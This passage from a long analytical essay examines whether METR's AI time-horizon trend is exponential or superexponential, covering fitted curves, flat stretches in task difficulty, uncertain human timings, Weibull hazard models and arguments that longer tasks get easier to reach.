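|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (5.3 to 66) | 3.2 | 6.1 | 14 |

The single exponential falls further behind the measured horizons over time, and is below the whole interval for Opus 4.6. The kinked exponential is closer for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and the r = 0.9 curve for o3 and Opus 4.6. The kinked exponential has the advantage of hindsight, because its 131-day doubling time comes partly from these later models, whereas *AI 2027* published r = 0.9 before most of them existed.

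By late 2026 the two are much further apart. On this r = 0.9 curve, the horizon would have doubled about every 60 days over the year to November 2026. Even averaged over three years, the doubling time would be about 88 days. Kinniment and colleagues' November estimate of 110 days is too slow to fit this curve, unless their newer measurements understate growth. A gentler curve with r = 0.95, drawn through the same two points, averages about 129 days over the final year. The estimate therefore counts against acceleration as strong as r = 0.9 starting in 2019, but it does not rule out weaker acceleration.

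The data also cover barely enough doublings to detect a shrinking doubling time. An observer who saw every improvement exactly would need about 14 doublings to tell r = 0.9 from exponential growth, according to Li and colleagues' approximate formula. Time horizons have doubled just over 14 times, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimates are far less exact than the formula assumes, and several of those doublings fall in the gaps between early models.

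People also chose the date of the kink after seeing where the data seemed to bend. With enough possible dates, some break will look convincing by chance. Kwa and colleagues recommended a change-point test, which accounts for the search over dates. Epoch AI's scoring on held-out data partly addresses the same problem.

An analysis can even find a slowdown in the growth of METR's horizons. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits them with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to estimate when growth starts to slow. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, not in their logarithms, so a 30-minute error counts equally for a five-hour horizon and a five-minute one, although it is 10% of the first and six times the second. As a result, the location of the bend depends largely on the newest models. The paper appeared on 4 February 2026, and later that month METR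 published a horizon for Opus 4.6 more than twice that of Opus 4.5.

### The best case for continuing acceleration

People who read the data as superexponential can point out that the pace has increased more than once, so their case doesn't have to rely on the 55-day doubling time. If the pace rose in 2024 and again in late 2025, a single curve may describe the data more simply than a growing number of straight lines.

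The strongest evidence for a second increase comes from Anthropic's models. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the models' progress on a benchmark index called AECI has been 1.9 times faster since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate for capabilities more broadly as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If it does, better models should speed up progress further, and the doubling time should keep falling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more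 capable than people, within a year.

Another argument is that measuring horizons at a fixed 50% success rate hides the acceleration. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI can approach human reliability on long tasks while its 50% horizon still looks modest. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's human testers at each task length and projects human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. In comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the author says the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, favours a hyperbola for this human-relative measure.

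The same author concedes that METR's own measure does not yet support superexponential growth very well. The analysis also depends heavily on the human failure rate. If that rate is artificially high, as METR believes, the models look closer to human level than they are. The author estimates that a stronger human baseline would move the crossover from early to late 2026.

Greenblatt expects superexponential growth eventually, but in August 2025 he still considered a pure exponential a good fit to the data. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that, before models could do one-month tasks 80% of the time, superexponential growth would make doubling times average half the 170 days he expected. Greenblatt reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* put the chance at about 35%.

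The AECI result is newer evidence, but it covers one company's models and about a year of progress. If growth in time horizons had sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 4.3 months would have fallen to about 2.3, well below the 3.6 in METR's November update. That update may average in slower growth from before October 2025, so both results could be right. Outsiders can check little of the case for a second speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

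## Whether an hour of task length is a fixed unit

Looking for a bend in METR's trend only makes sense if a doubling from three minutes to six is comparable with one from three hours to six. If the first is much easier for AI than the second, models that improve at a steady rate would move quickly through tasks that take minutes and slow down on tasks that take hours, and anyone who checked the chart halfway through would see acceleration.

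A little calculus makes the point general. Let a be a model's ability, on some scale where equal steps mean equal progress, and let L = g(a) be the logarithm of its time horizon. The curvature of the line on METR's chart is then

L″ = g′(a) a″ + g″(a) (a′)²

where one prime means a first derivative and two mean a second. If ability rises steadily, a″ is zero and the first term disappears. The second term stays, so the line bends upwards wherever g does and downwards wherever g does. Only if g is a straight line does a bend on the chart have to come from the models.

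### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Kwa and colleagues chose human time because it predicts well which tasks AI agents will fail. They observed that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any one of them, and longer tasks usually contain more actions. But METR's formula relies on the stronger assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's TH1.1 results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

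The analysis replaces the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend to fit the data. The spline allows difficulty to level off as tasks get longer, but not to fall. In the main model, each task also has its own difficulty, estimated from which AIs passed it, so two half-hour tasks need not be equally hard. The spline gives the average difficulty at each length, and the same spline applies to all 26 AIs.

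The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a typical two-minute one, although their lengths are almost four doublings apart. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

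The spline also predicts better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a model fitted to the other four. The spline scored better on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the gain came from six AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for some of these the spline's estimate falls outside METR's 95% interval. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest AIs.

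To see how a flat stretch can affect a trend, suppose a series of models gains one unit of ability every six months. Doubling the horizon takes one unit of ability outside the flat stretch, but only a quarter of a unit inside it.

| Horizon | Doublings | Months taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3 | 18 | 6 months |
| 2 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 6 | 1.5 months |
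| 30 minutes to 4 hours | 3 | 18 | 6 months |

After two years, an observer would have seen the doubling time fall to a quarter of what it was, and a superexponential curve would look like an excellent fit. After three and a half years, the observer would clearly see that the line had jumped once and then returned to its old slope.

Frontier models crossed most of the flat stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. If that stretch were the main cause of their faster growth, the doubling time should have lengthened again in 2025, once horizons were past half an hour. Instead, the horizon kept doubling faster than on the original trend, even if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval.

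METR's published horizons probably never contained the full jump. METR fits each model's curve to its results on tasks of every length, from seconds to many hours, so the fitted curve cuts across the flat stretch instead of following it. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each AI's underlying ability without converting them into human time. When they stretched and shifted these estimates to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's points almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own spline did. The rescaled estimates typically differ from METR's points by about a quarter of a doubling.

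METR's chart is therefore better read as a graph of ability than of human time. In these models, a given gain in ability multiplies an AI's odds of success on every task by the same factor. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier example, one doubling on METR's chart multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The faster growth since 2024 also appears on this scale, so the flat stretch is less likely to have caused it. The flat stretch is a bigger problem for the axis labels, because an AI that METR puts at ten minutes may have a noticeably different true 50% horizon.

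Forecasters need those labels because their milestones are tasks that take a person a month or a year. METR's TH1.1 tasks stop at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the nearly straight relationship should continue for longer tasks, and they sketch a possible continuation with new flat and steep parts. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes a little over seven months. If the relationship were as flat in that range as it is in the range in the table, the growth would take less than two months. If each doubling in that range needed twice as much ability as before, it would take 15 months.

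Outside software, the time a task takes humans may hardly work as a measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of paid work.

### Uncertain human times

METR treats the time a human takes on each task as if it were known exactly. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable timings, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Many of the other times come from only a few people.

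These uncertainties barely affected the doubling time in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but they widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the latest pace.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope, and has asked METR for the data. The people METR timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones. If they were twice as fast, a task that took them 16 hours would take the less skilled group 32, so the distance from a one-minute task to this one would be 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9. A measured doubling time of 120 days would then really be about 109 days, and progress would be faster than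 METR's chart suggests.

If the skill of the people timed on the tasks rose evenly with task length, correcting for it would make the trend steeper but keep it straight. A sudden change in skill would matter more for the argument about acceleration. For example, if METR had used unusually fast specialists only for tasks above eight hours, the longest tasks would look too short and an upward bend in the trend would not show on the chart.

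### Running out of long tasks

METR warns about TH1.1 horizons above 16 hours because few tasks are that long. On the imaginary curve with a β of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 37% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would pass 51%. If the suite had ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add one or two passes.

Only new tasks can add much information, because repeated runs of a task mostly give the same result as the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result. The straight-line model would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

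The problem was visible before horizons got near 16 hours. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in the discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is especially uncertain because only failures can limit a horizon estimate from above, and a strong model has few failures. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess the human time for long tasks.

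When a model fails few of the longest tasks, its results on shorter tasks can affect its estimated horizon in odd ways. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes would lower its 50% horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers for each model, h and β. Removing the short-task failures makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

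In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) acknowledges a similar quirk: better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but had kept the simple one partly because it is easier to understand. By March, it was warning that as models passed more of the suite, its results depended more and more on such choices. A month later, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

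### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded with a new task suite, TH2, and Kinniment and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

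The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. A work week is well beyond the 16 hours at which TH1.1 became unreliable.

Most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. METR extended the top of the chart's range by relying less on measured times. Kinniment and colleagues accompany their result with robustness checks and diagnostics of the time horizon, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that uncertainty in human times has little effect on the slope as long as the errors don't grow with task length. Errors that do grow with length could distort the slope more. Over a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months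 gives 3.3 doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, and models reached those tasks during that year, one of the 3.3 doublings would come from estimation error and the real doubling time would be about five months. If the estimates were too low, the real doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

The update also covers tasks that need judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

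According to Faisal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

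These results complicate the time scale because an hour of judgment may be much harder for an AI than an hour of coding. Training may be widening the difference. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. Checking is easy for code but hard for something like choosing a research direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports much shorter horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google than METR's trend implies.

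Month-long projects probably involve more judgment than day-long ones. If so, each doubling of the time horizon will be harder than the last. Steady progress in AI would then look like a slowdown on a chart of realistic work, though perhaps not on a chart limited to tasks that a program can score.

### Does capability have a unit?

The formula at the start of this section assumed an interval scale, on which equal steps of ability mean equal progress. Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on such a scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much of a change as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI has no scale like this. Test scores don't have equal units either. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50% better. Lewis argues that without equal units, it makes no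 sense to ask whether capability is accelerating.

His main example uses METR's time horizons for two successive models, 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. That is absurd, but it only rules out reading horizons on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which seems much more reasonable.

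Lewis argues that logarithms suit the data because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. A child might take minutes over a multiplication that an adult answers instantly, and a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon could take most adults weeks of study. Psychologists find a similar pattern in response times, which tend to vary by ratios rather than fixed amounts. Steadily improving AI would then have an exponentially growing time horizon because of how human task times grow, even if nothing about AI itself were exponential. The models' raw scores fit this account, since each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model passes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon.

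On this account, the logarithm of the horizon rises in step with ability, so g is a straight line and an upward bend in METR's chart means that ability itself is speeding up. But Lewis suspects that the 2024 bend comes from how METR built its suite. The easiest quarter or so of the tasks are single steps that take a person a few seconds, and most of the rest require many steps. The trend in raw scores gets steeper at about the point where models can do the single-step tasks and further gains come from the longer ones.

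Tasks with many steps separate models more sharply than tasks with few. If a single mistake fails the task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. Raising its reliability to 95% a step brings this to 36%. METR's formula uses one slope for short and long tasks, so a constant rate of improvement could appear to speed up once a model's results depend mostly on the longer tasks.

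A similar artefact could affect the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sped up at around the same time. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models were trained for. If the index does have this artefact, it and METR's horizons don't independently confirm each other. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that didn't speed up, fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

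METR's early data suggest that this explains at most part of the acceleration. Even when Kwa and colleagues left out every task under a minute, horizons grew much faster in 2024 than over 2023 to 2025 as a whole. The join between short and long tasks can't explain that difference, although the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes might explain some of it. Nor can the join explain fast growth in 2025 and 2026, when frontier models were well past the single-step tasks. An artefact of this kind would change the measured growth rate only once, but the case for superexponential growth depends on the rate continuing to rise.

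The strongest reply to Lewis is that forecasters don't need a unit of capability, because human time matters in its own right. Lewis grants that time has a true zero and real multiples. An employer pays about twice as much for two weeks of a programmer's work as for one, whether or not the longer job takes twice the intelligence. It would be worth knowing when an AI will be able to do month-long software projects, even if nobody could say how much more capable it was than the AI before it.

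How much work fits in a month depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired test-takers at tasks from maintaining METR's code. Lewis uses this difference to argue that tasks have no fixed length. A tenfold difference equals about a year of growth in AI time horizons at the latest rate. Measuring tasks against one kind of worker, such as a competent newcomer to the project, removes much of this ambiguity.

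Changing the scale doesn't settle how to extend the trend, because choosing a scale and choosing a functional form are the same decision. Exponential growth is a straight line if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the horizon H. The curve from *AI 2027*, with r = 0.9, is a straight line if the axis shows H^(−0.152), which falls steadily and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. Both scales show the same measurements and put the models in the same order. In the earlier example starting from 16 hours, a straight line reaches a horizon of a century of work after 49 months on the first scale and after 27 months on the second. To prefer one line over the other, a forecaster needs some account of what makes long tasks hard for AI and whether that difficulty gets easier to overcome.

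## Arguments that longer tasks become progressively easier to reach

Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument of this kind in March 2025, when METR first published its trend. He considered an AI that can reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years. If its horizon doubled every six months, it would need four more doublings, or two more years, before it could do tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo found this hard to believe, because whatever lets an AI complete a ten-year project should also let it complete a 160-year one. He concluded that at some point AI must jump to tasks of any length, and suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. Doubling times would shrink in this way even if AI never sped up AI research, which is a separate reason to expect acceleration.

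METR's revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, contains a similar argument. If an AI can do everything human experts can with at least 80% success, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish a date. Horizons could double every seven months until 2045 and then jump, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 can accept every step without changing their mind about 2027. Accepting the argument could even push a forecast later, because a forecaster who would have considered a ten-year horizon sufficient would now require an infinite one.

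Whether the horizon becomes infinite also depends on how AIs are scored. Kokotajlo soon conceded that under METR's absolute scoring, the horizon could grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite. But even a finite horizon might indicate superhuman ability, because METR times only successful human attempts, and those can be rare for very hard tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. An AI that succeeded at half of all such tasks would have a 50% horizon of seven years, and it would probably be better than any human expert.

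### Skills that serve tasks of every length

Kokotajlo's second argument is a reason to expect the trend to bend sooner. If an AI can do tasks up to some length but no further, it must lack a skill that longer tasks need. People have a limited number of skills that AIs lack, and most of these probably matter on fairly short tasks already. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. If AIs pick up skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last.

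Eli Lifland, who worked on the *AI 2027* forecast with Kokotajlo, later described which skills these might be. Someone working on a long project splits the work into parts, attempts one, then moves on, tries again or changes the plan. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand would mostly take better planning and error correction, which help with every long task. Learning on the job would also help with every long task.

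AIs have improved at some of these skills. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, released a year later. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed runs, while o1 did so in only two. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder. But progress on a general skill doesn't necessarily make the trend superexponential. Steady improvement in error recovery may have helped keep it exponential.

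A limited supply of missing skills also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Suppose AIs lack 200 skills and learn 20 of them every 3.6 months. If the next doubling needs 20 new skills and each later one needs 10% fewer, all the doublings together need 200. This gives the r = 0.9 curve, which goes to infinity after 36 months. If each of the next ten doublings needs 20 skills instead, AIs still learn all 200 in 36 months, but growth is exactly exponential until then. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach about eight years of work and then jump to infinity. Both versions fit Kokotajlo's argument, but only the first would show faster-than-exponential growth in the data before the horizon became infinite.

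Skills needed for longer tasks may also take longer to learn. titotal points out that short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones. An amateur might get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long one takes experience. Language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, so the shortage could affect them more than it affects people. Feedback is also slower, because a bad decision early in a year-long project may not cause trouble for months. If each doubling needed 10% fewer skills but each skill took 20% longer to learn, each doubling would take 8% longer than the last, so growth would be slower than exponential.

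Kwa and colleagues saw signs of the feedback problem. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for each probe. Without tests or some other easy check, agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. They also tended to guess how a tool worked and read the instructions only after getting an error. Real projects offer less guidance than METR's tasks. Rein told AXRP that much of the difficulty in the real world is working out what to do.

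METR's researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time, to see whether messiness slows AI progress. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about eight percentage points. But AIs improved about equally on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness therefore didn't visibly slow progress, at least over the narrow range METR could test.

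### Constant and falling failure rates

One way to test the skills argument is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. If AIs are getting better at recovering from errors, their chance of success should fall less steeply as tasks get longer.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest model in the field, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. As in radioactive decay, the AI's 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an AI with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 12.5% for a three-hour task.

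AIs would succeed less often at longer tasks if a long task were a chain of steps and any failed step ruined the whole. This model explains why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. It would also mean that AIs are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The 50% horizon would double whenever the failure rate per step halved, so a seven-month doubling time would mean the failure rate halves every seven months.

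If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon should also be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR measured ratios of four to six. Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of four close enough, given how noisy the data are, but he noticed that the human results didn't fit a constant rate. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

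Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate change over the course of a task. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard extension of the constant-rate model, which can be written as

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on, so an AI that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values of k between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for METR's human testers. The table compares three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

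| | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 (human testers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-minute tasks | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. It also raises the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is 3.1^(1/k). METR's ratio of four to six corresponds to a k of roughly 0.8 to 0.6, in line with Hamilton's estimates.

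In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard rate. The Weibull curve was bound to fit at least as well, since it includes the constant rate as a special case, but Ord was persuaded because every model's shape parameter k was significantly below 1, which means the hazard rate falls during a task.

A falling failure rate alone isn't enough to show that growth is superexponential. If k stays at 0.6 and the failure rate halves at regular intervals, each halving adds 1.7 doublings to the horizon, and the trend on a logarithmic chart is still a straight line. For the trend to bend upwards, k would also have to fall as models improve. The next table shows what would happen if an AI's success rate on one-minute tasks stayed at 94% while its k fell in equal steps.

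| k | 50% horizon | Doublings since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 hour | |
| 0.5 | 2.3 hours | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 7.7 hours | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 60 hours | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 3,600 hours | 5.9 |

If k were zero, the AI would succeed at 94% of tasks of every length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. Kokotajlo has a similar AI in mind, one so good at keeping a project on course that the project's length no longer matters.

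So far, k doesn't seem to have changed much. Hamilton found no relation between k and a model's size, and Ord reports little change as models improved. Longer horizons came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. This counts against the idea that AIs have already been gaining the kind of skill that would make the trend superexponential, although Hamilton warns against reading too much into estimates of k from so little data. The Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's own. Each fit better for seven models, even though the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of the length METR's does.

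### Easy and hard tasks in the same average

A k below 1 may come from a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than from AIs becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose an AI's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and ten minutes on hard ones, and half of the tasks at each length are easy. Its average success rate drops from nearly 100% on the shortest tasks to 74% on ten-minute tasks, but only from 47% on one-hour tasks to 44% on two-hour tasks. By then the AI is failing almost all the hard tasks, so the average depends almost entirely on the easy ones, and the failure rate appears to fall.

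Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proved that a mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizons meet that condition, at four to six times its 80% horizons. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant failure rate, but a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than most estimates for real AIs. The same curves are even compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task.

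Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. In Zhao's model, if the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6 within each task, so AIs would become more likely to fail as they went along, whereas the skills argument depends on their becoming less likely to fail.

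But this result assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, which may be false. Zhao ran four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read in the prompt. So a long task can be harder from its first step, as well as having more steps. METR records only whether a run succeeded, so its data can't show whether AIs become more or less reliable partway through.

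### Measuring AI against people

The infinite-horizon argument is stronger if models are measured against people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's human-relative horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The testers did better on longer tasks because their success rate fell more slowly as task length increased.

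On METR's curves, the crossing point is

x = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

Here x is the number of doublings in task length above one minute. The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For each curve, a is the log-odds on a one-minute task and b is how much they drop each time the task doubles in length, which is the β in METR's formula. AIs have higher log-odds than the testers on short tasks, but theirs have fallen faster as tasks get longer. As b_AI falls towards b_human, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon goes to infinity. An AI with an infinite horizon would still fail at nearly all very long tasks, but people would fail even more often.

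A finite improvement is therefore enough to make the horizon infinite. If b falls steadily, the human-relative horizon will grow superexponentially and become infinite on a definite date. The analysis found that this horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. In a comparison of exponential and hyperbolic fits, the hyperbola got 99% of the statistical weight for the human-relative horizon and 45% for METR's. The fit left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the analysis warns that the result is sensitive to such choices. The hyperbola predicted that AIs would overtake the testers on tasks of every length in September 2026.

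The result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure is. Its b was 0.40 and the testers' was 0.38, which puts the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The crossing point for the previous model in the analysis, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 440 minutes. If Opus 4.5's b had been 0.42, with the same success on one-minute tasks, its crossing point would have been about five and a half years of work.

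The human curve matters just as much. It gives METR's testers a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. If properly motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, Opus 4.5's horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 36, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The predicted date when AI overtakes people moves much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would succeed 80% of the time. Those dates assume that the hyperbola is right and that both success curves hold for tasks far longer than those METR tested on people.

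They also assume that b is falling. The author finds a downward trend, but a very noisy one. Extending it directly for OpenAI's models puts the catch-up at around 2029 instead of 2026. The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon depends only on b, and a commenter who listed this ratio for 12 OpenAI models found values between 3.5 and 6.8 in no clear order. Opus 4.5 had a ratio of nearly 11. In the Weibull analysis, however, Hamilton found that its k was still like other AIs' and that its overall failure rate had become similar to the testers', which left Ord "pretty puzzled". The case for a human-like drop in reliability thus depends largely on one model and on the choice of curve.

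### When the bend would start and how sharp it would be

Even if longer tasks become easier to reach, a forecast must specify the task length at which this starts and how large the effect is. *AI 2027*'s forecasters guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal confirms that this roughly matches each doubling being 10% easier than the last, since each jump is about six doublings, but objects that no measurement supports the guess. The forecasters were also unsure whether the guess would carry over from people to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

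Small changes to a guess like this greatly change the predicted date. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, "half as hard" puts the singularity 33 months away, while "three-quarters as hard" puts it 77 months away. Few people could say from experience which is closer to the truth. METR's researchers left superexponential forecasts out of their paper because they could not determine from their data whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster.

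It is equally uncertain where the effect starts. In December 2025, Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. He thought a four-month project needed much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and that the difference between a one-hour task and a four-hour task was smaller. By his estimates, the r = 0.9 curve bends too much at short horizons because it applies the same 10% reduction at every length.

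Making the curve's upward bend depend on task length answers titotal's objection that the starting horizon has no effect on the date of the singularity. Lifland replied that a less capable AI should also have a longer first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on what the AI can already do. A shorter starting horizon would then delay the whole curve. But this makes it more important to know the task length at which doublings start to get easier, which the skills argument doesn't specify.

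METR's data up to early 2026 could hardly have shown a bend that starts at horizons of weeks or months, so their roughly straight line is only weak evidence against one. Horizons had reached about a work week by November 2026, so the first real test is close, but the result will not be clear quickly. Starting from 40 hours at the latest pace, a curve with r = 0.9 would reach a working month only about 12 days before an exponential.

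## Compute, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research as drivers

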